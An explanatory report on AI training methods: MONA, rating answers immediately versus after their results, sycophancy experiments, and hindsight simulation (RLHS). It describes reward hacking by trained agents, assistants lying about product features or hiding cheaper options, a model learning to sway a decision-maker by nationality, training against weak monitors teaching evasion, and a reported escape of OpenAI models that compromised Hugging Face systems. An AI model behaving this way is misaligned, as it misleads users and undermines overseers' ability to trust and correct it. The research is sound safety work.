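Suppose there is no discount and the overseer gives Maya's later answers the same approval as before. If M is 1, the objective adds Maya's ratings from weeks 1 and 2 to the approval for the answer in week 3. Frank advice wins with 9 points, against 7 for reassurance and 5 for fostering reliance. If M is 3, all four ratings count and approval no longer does, so fostering reliance wins with 17. If the overseer foresees nothing, fostering reliance already wins when M is 2, with 12 points against 11 for each of the others. In this example, good approval makes a longer horizon safer, but only while the objective still includes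 it.

Ratings beyond the formula's cut-off can still affect a choice indirectly. If M is 1, the assistant's choice in week 1 depends on Maya's rating in week 2, which depends on what the assistant does that week. Training has shaped what it does in week 2 partly through her rating in week 3, so the week 3 rating can affect the week 1 choice. Farquhar and colleagues say such effects are hard to predict for any horizon longer than one step, though they expect them to be milder than those of optimizing for the whole task.

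Developers must also decide how much work counts as one step. MONA offers no protection within a step, so a very long step would defeat its purpose. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the system could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For an AI research agent, this might mean having someone assess its approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. He thought developers would have to determine the safe length partly by studying possible threats and partly by testing how well their overseers judge steps of different lengths.

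### Replacing perfect approval with a learned overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly. Developers won't have such an agent for most tasks that matter, so they will have to train an overseer from examples. Heath (2026) made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

He started with data the DeepMind team had released from a neural-network version of the experiment. He then built an overseer from two simple classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

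| | Ordinary training (released data) | MONA with perfect approval (released data) | MONA with a learned overseer (Heath's best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it rarely did the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The result doesn't show whether MONA prevented hacking or the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything.

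Longer training might settle this. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With more training, the agent could have learned the task or found a way to exploit errors in the classifiers. Heath tested only this gridworld and ran most settings once. He worked alone as an independent researcher and used AI agents for part of the coding and experiments, but he published the code and outputs for others to check. The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval confirm what the released data contain, but he did not retrain those agents at full length. His pilot mainly identifies the next problem, which is building an overseer from imperfect data that is still good enough to teach the agent the task.

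### What the method gives up

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think a system trained with MONA would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn such a move, because human overseers would not have approved of it beforehand.

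Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but did not call it foolish. Filan thought some opening moves discovered by AI programs were better examples, since they look bad to people until someone plays out the next ten moves or so. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea, since how much performance is lost by using MONA depends on how much better a system can become than the overseer who scores it.

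Lindner was optimistic that it could become much better. He often recognises excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself, and he expected an agent trained on such judgements to become a better researcher than he is. The experiments offer some support, because the language models' true performance improved during MONA training. In the programming task, however, the overseer had an advantage, because the researchers had told only the model in training to program badly.

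A system trained with MONA will also usually earn a lower measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, even when its work is better, because only ordinary training maximises the total measured reward. A developer who compares the two by a faulty training reward will choose the wrong one. To see any benefit from MONA, the developer needs a separate and more trustworthy test.

MONA needs somewhat less computation than ordinary training because it doesn't pass rewards back through earlier steps, but Lindner agreed that collecting good approval would probably cost more than this saves. However, he said that in some experiments the system made better use of the training data because it found good first steps more easily and then explored from there.

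MONA's short horizon does not prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge single steps. In Maya's case, the approval can lower the total for reassurance only if the overseer sees that reassurance will leave Maya worse off.

Lindner described current RLHF, with its one-answer horizon, as "kind of MONA already". A developer who already trains chat assistants this way would mostly need to collect better approval to adopt MONA. The shorter horizon would make more of a difference for agents that carry out long tasks.

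### Whether the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They expected developers to be able to detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and noted that people were using the systems in relatively low-stakes ways. They thought developers should improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. Training a system against a weak monitor can teach the system to avoid detection, much as a weak antibiotic can select for resistant bacteria.

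OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. This makes it harder to assume that developers will catch failures while the stakes are low, but it does not show that MONA would have prevented the incident.

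Researchers had debated this drawback in public soon after MONA appeared. One commenter on the announcement suspected that a computer-using agent trained on approval alone would learn actions that looked good to its judges but achieved nothing. A member of the MONA team replied that occasional mistakes in approval would make such an agent inefficient but not useless. If the task was to book a table and an overseer wrongly approved a click on the restaurant's menu, she could still approve going back and clicking the booking link. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which he thought would prevent many mistakes at little risk.

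The commenter then asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. The researcher answered that companies overlook useful ideas, and that serious reward hacking was still rare, so companies had little reason to accept a lower measured reward to prevent it.

In a separate discussion in February 2025, a member of the MONA team argued that developers could use the method in production almost immediately, because it had been about as hard to implement as ordinary reinforcement learning. He saw no point in doing so while cheaper methods worked well enough, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how large the cost would be. Another safety researcher doubted that further work on MONA should be a priority. He argued that companies would shorten the horizon on their own if long-horizon training caused visible problems, but would need strong evidence before paying to prevent invisible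 ones. He expected invisible long-term reward hacking to be uncommon in the systems likely to do much of AI safety research, and he would rather spend the money on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

The MONA researcher replied that a problem could have visible effects even if nobody recognised its cause. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding assistant to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Bugs appear months later, and the company blames bad luck. If the company also trained an assistant with MONA, it could notice that the second assistant's code caused fewer bugs, even without identifying the missing checks as the reason. The sceptic found this plausible and said it would become much more likely once long-horizon training began to cause failures in real products.

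They still differed over how likely invisible failures were in the systems that matter most. The MONA researcher also favored starting early for a practical reason. He thought the biggest open question was how to provide approval that leads to good performance, and he predicted that a company that first tried MONA in response to a crisis would do it badly. In Heath's pilot, the learned overseer prevented hacking but taught the agent little, which is consistent with the researcher's concern, though the pilot is too small to confirm it.

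As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a developer adopting MONA for a deployed system. Some companies reward individual steps of a model's reasoning, which is called process supervision, but Lindner said that they typically still optimize the sum of those rewards. Most of the original team moved on to other work after the paper, and one member invited others to test MONA on realistic tasks and narrow its performance gap with ordinary training.

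## What a rating given on the spot cannot register

MONA works only as well as its overseer can predict an answer's consequences. In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to make this prediction, often without being asked to. Critics of immediate ratings think that people can't do this reliably, and that training then builds their mistakes into the system's behavior.

### The argument, premise by premise

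The critics' premise is that much of an answer's value often lies in its consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that someone who rates advice on the spot is therefore rating what she expects to come of it, and that the advice itself can raise those expectations. The reply may be the most detailed assessment Maya has of her situation, so an assistant that confidently tells her she is in the right also leads her to expect that the conflict will go her way. Training on her ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not they are met.

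That last step depends on what kind of mistakes she makes. Let V(a) be what answer a turns out to be worth to her, r(a) the rating she gives it on the same scale, and e(a) the error in her guess:

r(a) = V(a) + e(a)

Training favours a high r, so a point gained through error counts as much as a point of real benefit. A worse answer a beats a better answer b whenever

e(a) − e(b) > V(b) − V(a)

If Maya is equally over-hopeful about every answer, the errors cancel and the better answer still gets the higher rating. If her errors are random, they average out over many ratings. So the critics have to show that the errors depend on features a system can learn to produce, such as confidence or agreement, and not just that people guess badly.

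### Four losses

Results that come after the rating are the simplest case. Maya gives frank advice a 3 before she has spoken to her manager, and her rating stays a 3 even if the talk goes well. Anderson and colleagues note that companies rarely observe whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the problem she came with.

Other effects are too small to notice in any one answer. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. That reply is fine on its own. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at her situation, and no rating of a single answer will reflect that effect.

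Measuring long-term outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to work out which answers caused them. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Long-term results are scarce and noisy, so training relies instead on whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval or engagement.

A hypothetical example shows how much harder it is to detect the effect of one answer than the combined effect of twenty. Suppose twenty reassuring answers each lower a user's well-being by 0.05 points, the effects add up, and other events in users' lives make well-being vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers compare users who got these answers with users who got better ones, and want the expected difference to equal two standard errors. If all twenty answers are replaced, they need about 8 users in each group. If only one is replaced, they need about 3,200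 in each.

Growing reliance is harder to trace to an answer, because it is a change in the person. With a one-step training horizon, Maya's later dependence doesn't count against the answer. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people whose reliance on an assistant grew over weeks, along with sleep loss, social withdrawal and grandiose beliefs. These reports describe extreme cases and have no comparison group, so they can't show how often this happens or how much of it the assistant caused.

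The advice also affects Maya's manager, but nobody asks him to rate it. Anderson and colleagues point out that training on the current user's satisfaction mostly misses effects on other people and on the facts a society shares. Maya also never sees how her month would have gone with different advice. Asking her to rate the answer later would capture delayed results, but not what she had no way of observing.

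### Checkable tasks, skilled raters and plain mistakes

For some work the first premise is mostly false. Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for coding, summaries and retrieval. Users can run the program or compare the summary with the original, so they have little to guess about. Exceptions include a coding assistant, discussed in the debate over MONA, that leaves out error checks and causes bugs months later.

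A skilled rater can also guess well how things will turn out. A career adviser who has seen many people confront their managers has a fair idea of how Maya's talk will go, and developers can hire such people. Ordinary users have some discernment too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and people adopted the badly justified advice less often.

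In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants in total. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall. They also preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A single overall preference would have hidden that exception, which suggests that developers can learn more by asking skilled raters several questions. But the experts were comparing texts, so their rankings can't show which advice would have served people better.

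Another objection is that a high rating for flattery may be a plain misjudgement that has little to do with time. Suppose a friend points out, just before Maya rates the reassuring answer, that it ignored her manager's side entirely. If she then gives it a lower rating than she otherwise would have, she had overlooked something in front of her that a more careful rater could have caught. Timing is essential to the problem only if nothing anyone knew that day would have changed her score. The distinction affects the remedy, since a second look would catch a rater's oversights with far less effort than following people for months.

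### Advice that people follow without a lasting benefit

Evidence for the whole argument has to show both that ratings diverge from how much people benefit from the answers and that training on such ratings made systems behave as they do. Most experiments with people address only the first claim, because the researchers decide how the system behaves.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had personal information about the participant and how much its instructions stressed safety and practical steps. Participants rated the conversation straight afterwards, and about 95 per cent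 of them answered further questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent had followed it. This supports the critics' first premise, that people act on what the assistant tells them.

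Advice on a personal matter didn't make people better off than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 points lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.03 lower). At follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

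This is indirect evidence of a gap between ratings and outcomes. The advice brought no extra benefit, which is different from highly rated advice doing harm. The brief drop in well-being also shows that an early measure can make a conversation look worse than it later proves to be. The researchers aimed to make the advice safe, and they filtered out the few replies that a second model flagged as harmful. They changed GPT-4o's instructions but not its training, so the results can't show whether feedback had shaped how it gives advice.

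### Appeal that fades while attachment grows

A single conversation is too short to test for growing reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the warmth of the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal computations. Each participant talked to one of five versions, chosen at random. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

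People rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment each week. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

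The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people found them slightly less engaging over time and the cold versions slightly more so. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups, somewhat faster with the warm versions. After four weeks, warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

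This is direct evidence that first-session ratings can differ from a model's later effects. A developer who collected ratings in the first session would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm model a month later, and would learn nothing about their attachment to it. The most extreme warmth put people off, so immediate ratings do set some limit on warmth. But engagement and attachment peaked at the same moderate setting, so tuning a model for engagement would also produce attachment.

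Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants fitted this pattern, and the researchers estimate that warm versions added one such person for every 23 people exposed to them. For emotional conversations with a warm version, the estimate was one for every 11 people, compared with political conversations with a cold version.

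The evidence of attachment is less consistent in participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ reliably on average. Because the timetable was fixed, the researchers also couldn't see whether attached users would have talked to the model more often. Their findings come closer to showing that a month of daily use had no health benefit than to showing that it caused harm.

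The model's warmth came from the researchers rather than from user feedback. Kirk and colleagues think training on ratings from single interactions may explain why ordinary assistants have become more social. They tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend fits their explanation, but companies changed much else about their models in those years.

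### Flattery within a single session

In the experiments on flattery, ratings and outcomes diverge within an hour or so. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most readers of an online forum had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in a live chat of eight turns.

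The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | First imagined dispute experiment (804 people) | Second imagined dispute experiment (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
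| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

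The second experiment also tested whether scepticism protects people. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much. So a low rating doesn't guarantee that an answer had little effect on the rater.

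The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral condition. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same research, the researchers instructed one version of the model in the live chat to treat the user's behaviour as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unjustified and unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may come from participants' dislike of being condemned. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so the participants who felt less inclined to apologise did not necessarily have worse judgement.

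The participants reported their intentions straight after the exchange, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person. The "dependence" in the title was measured by trust and willingness to return, not by observed use. The study therefore shows a gap between ratings and immediate effects on judgement, which fits the misjudgement objection better than the objection that some effects come after the rating. However, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which points to effects the rater never sees.

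Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 existing AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They suspect that training on user satisfaction is partly responsible. Their experiments with people can't confirm this, because the flattery in those experiments came from instructions rather than from such training.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested flattery on coding, a task where success is supposed to show at once. It asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two short programs, each with four planted errors, that train a prediction model. Every student used two chatbots built on the same OpenAI model, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them.

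With the flattering chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and got significantly worse results. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference between them.

The students could measure how well their prediction model performed at any time. But a novice who sees a mediocre score can't tell what she would have achieved with better help, and the researchers had deliberately left open which performance measure mattered most. Immediate ratings of code are therefore safer to rely on when the rater knows what good work looks like. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. If the ratings really were equal, training on them would give no reason to prefer the better chatbot, whereas training on the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected would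 favour the worse one. In both studies the researchers built the flattery in themselves, so neither shows that feedback caused it.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used an automated tool designed to protect privacy to classify 1.5 million conversations. They looked for disempowerment potential, their term for an exchange's potential to leave people with false beliefs or with value judgements that weren't truly their own, or to lead them to act against their values.

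The most common kind of severe case, in which the user might come to hold distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were substantially higher when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations the assistant wrote complete romantic messages for users, who seemed to send them word for word and return for the next one. Some people who sent messages the assistant had drafted later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs.

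The researchers then examined conversations with user feedback and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. The critics would predict this, but the flagged conversations might not have done any harm. The higher ratings therefore show that users more often approved of risky conversations, which is weaker evidence than showing that they more often approved of harmful ones. People also choose when to leave feedback, and those who do may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case their approval isn't just a short-term impulse.

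A further test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to showing what the feedback does in training. They examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more disempowerment potential, and it did not reliably discourage such responses. An assistant trained on those scores would sometimes be rewarded for disempowering people. The test doesn't establish that this happened to any released version of Claude. Disempowerment potential in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't identify a cause and note that the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

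### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best evidence that feedback caused the behaviour comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. OpenAI meant the update to make the model more intuitive, but withdrew it in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. Bo and colleagues recount that the company traced the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the new signal had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

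OpenAI could inspect its own training process, so its diagnosis deserves some weight. But OpenAI made the diagnosis after the fact, and outsiders can't repeat the training with and without the new signal. The withdrawal shows that the company and much of the public judged the answers to be bad, which they could do by reading them. It doesn't show how users fared afterwards.

For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence that the ratings came too early. By OpenAI's account, its older reward signal had limited flattery better than users' clicks did. If that signal also relied on people's immediate judgements, as standard RLHF does, then who gave the ratings and what they were asked mattered more than how long they waited.

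GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update, and the new signal seems to have strengthened that tendency. For their imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier version of the model, from November 2024, and picked disputes in which it sided with the person whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong.

### Ratings that matched what came later

Some answers people gave on the spot did predict what they did later. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report two to three weeks later that they had. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not reliably improve the prediction, perhaps because people who valued the advice had already said they intended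 to follow it. So participants could predict their own behaviour, but a developer who rewarded a model for giving advice that people followed would still not know whether following it helped them. In an exploratory analysis, people more often followed advice from conversations in which the model had flattered them.

The helpfulness ratings collected by Kirk and colleagues came closer to tracking benefit. People found the warm versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, and warmth made no difference to their health after four weeks. The helpfulness ratings also ranked topics correctly. Averaged over the month, people rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and those who had emotional conversations ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations).

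These matches are between group averages, so they don't show that one person's rating predicts her own later health. They do suggest that the wording of the question can matter as much as its timing. The judgement that warm versions were no more helpful held all month, so the researchers didn't need to wait four weeks to get it. A developer who had asked only which model was more engaging would have chosen the warm one. But asking about helpfulness doesn't fully solve the problem, because the novices in the coding experiment rated a chatbot that corrected their mistakes just as helpful as one that endorsed them.

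## Rating an answer after its results are known

Immediate ratings miss an answer's long-term effects. One remedy is to show raters how the answer turned out before they score it. Waiting for real results is slow, and people would have to act on bad advice before anyone learned it was bad. Liang and colleagues therefore have a model simulate the results. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), changes what raters know when they score an answer and leaves the rest of RLHF mostly unchanged.

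### How hindsight simulation works

In the shopping version of RLHS, each training example goes through four stages:

- A simulated customer, played by a language model, asks the assistant about three products.
- The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
- A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed.
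- A rater, who can be a person or another language model, judges the conversation in light of that result.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference from ordinary RLHF with two quantities. The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit the person expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the benefit to be expected given the world model's information about the facts. If U is the benefit she gets from acting on the advice, and s is the state of the world, such as the true features of each television, then

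foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

In both cases she acts on what the assistant told her. The two values differ only in the circumstances in which she is assumed to act.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the customer needs 8K resolution and none of the televisions has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant says that one of them has 8K resolution and she is 95 per cent sure it is right, she buys it, and the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing and the value is 0. A rating based on her expectations therefore favours the lie. A world model with the correct specifications gives the lie a hindsight value of −1, so a rating based on hindsight favours the truth.

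The lie raised the foresight value by changing both what the customer bought and what she expected from it. Hindsight value removes the second effect, as long as the simulated result doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. To prevent that dependence, developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Raising the customer's hopes can then improve the assistant's rating only by changing her decision.

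Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. But the errors can still distort training. If the world model wrongly gave the television a 60 per cent chance of having 8K resolution, the lie would have a hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would be rated above the truth, so the assistant would learn to sell products that the world model overrates.

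The simulation also has to run for long enough. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, Liang and colleagues prove that the missing later steps can change the difference in benefit between two conversations by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and about 0.05 when N is 50. The paper treats ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, which may not be true if the assistant can change them.

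### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and, in the main experiments, also served as the world model. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer had one absolute requirement and needed to ask the assistant which products met it. The customer then compared the service at two stores, and 10,000 such comparisons made up the training data.

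The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that didn't meet her requirement scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best possible deal scored 1.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning against a reward model.

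| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings, with the larger model simulating results | Hindsight ratings, with the assistant's own model simulating results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction, although customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made true utility positive, even when the assistant's own model simulated the results. This supports the claim that the world model can be fairly weak as long as the assistant's statements don't influence it.

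The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and online courses. With Llama-2-7B, immediate ratings did less damage when the model learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons, with true utility falling to −0.51 instead of −0.71. This would be expected if the harm comes from optimising a flawed rating, since a model that keeps generating new answers for a reward model to score has more opportunity to exploit the flaw.

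Training on shopping conversations also affected answers to unrelated questions. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after RLHS. A measure of how much its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences (lower is better) changed less. It was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after RLHS. Learning to be truthful about product features therefore seems to have improved answers to other factual questions more than it reduced flattery.

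### The study with 200 people

Simulated customers may not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 participants in the United States. Each person received one of ten shopping tasks with an assigned requirement. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained with RLHS. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and read replies that the assistants had generated in advance.

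Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
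| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings of the RLHS assistant correlated with true utility, while those of the other assistant showed no significant correlation. People can judge advice well before they see its results if the information they have been given is true, but a misleading assistant distorts the evidence they use to judge it.

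The study tested hindsight under very favourable conditions. Each participant made one decision with a known correct answer, learned the result within minutes, and could easily tell which advice had led to it. That result was the main thing true utility measured. Maya's conflict with her manager has none of these features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with several stages may need simulations that adapt to what the person does. They also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as assistants.

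It is also uncertain how well language models can stand in for human raters. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of matching it in all ten.

### What the customer never finds out

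In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with RLHS told her that only the $950 model met her requirement. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the simulated result gave her no reason to complain.

The researchers' formula gives this purchase a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, which is a small loss. But the assistant still misled her, and the rating could not reflect that because she never learned about the cheaper dishwasher. Liang and colleagues concede that hindsight limited to the chosen product may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. They also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the rater receives full information. Developers can provide that for a simulated shop with three products, but nobody has the equivalent for the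 advice Maya didn't get.

### The objection from the MONA researchers

Farquhar and colleagues responded to RLHS by arguing that hindsight feedback makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to keep basing approval on prediction and deal with single-step hacks such as sycophancy in other ways.

They used their loan task to test what happens when approval depends on an action's results, which MONA forbids. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, which the model was supposed to ignore, but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time.

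In the altered version, the approval for a summary was the reward for the loan decision it led to. A frozen model, whose parameters stayed fixed, read the summary and made that decision. The training horizon was still one step, and the model in training could not coordinate with its own later decisions. It nevertheless learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model according to nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed.

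A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. If the approval for an action equals the future reward that a fixed policy would earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much total reward as that policy. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because MONA can then improve on the expert whose approval it learns from. But the theorem is about measured reward, so if the measure is faulty, the system may improve on the fixed policy by exploiting the fault.

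The paper describes the result as a return of multi-step reward hacking, since the high reward requires both the summary and the decision. But the model being trained produced only the summary, and an appendix calls a similar strategy a single-step hack because it needs little coordination between steps. The experiment therefore shows that a one-step horizon gives little protection when the score depends on a reader whom the system can influence. It is weaker evidence against rating with hindsight when the system can't influence the result.

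### Six ways of constructing approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe, by how much the approval relies on outcomes.

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Main drawback or risk |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | The system can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues from there | She may misjudge a plan that looks good |
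| She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack will produce it |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The action may nudge her into completing a hack without realising it |
| She lets the system finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | The system can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
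| She lets the system finish the task in reality and calculates approval from the rewards | Training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the main experiments, approval depended on the overseer's own prediction of how useful an action would be. The frozen-model experiment, in which a frozen model takes the overseer's place, illustrates the risk of having the overseer finish the task.

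RLHS is closest to that position on the scale. A simulated person acts on the advice, and the score depends on what happens to her. If the simulation also included later conversations with the assistant, RLHS would be closer to letting the system finish the task in a simulator. Asking the real Maya for a verdict after four weeks of advice would be even closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the assistant's later answers would affect her verdict on the first one.

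The scale is a useful guide to how much a score depends on outcomes, but it doesn't distinguish outcomes an assistant can change from those it can't. For example, an assistant can change whether a customer feels grateful, but not whether a television has 8K resolution.

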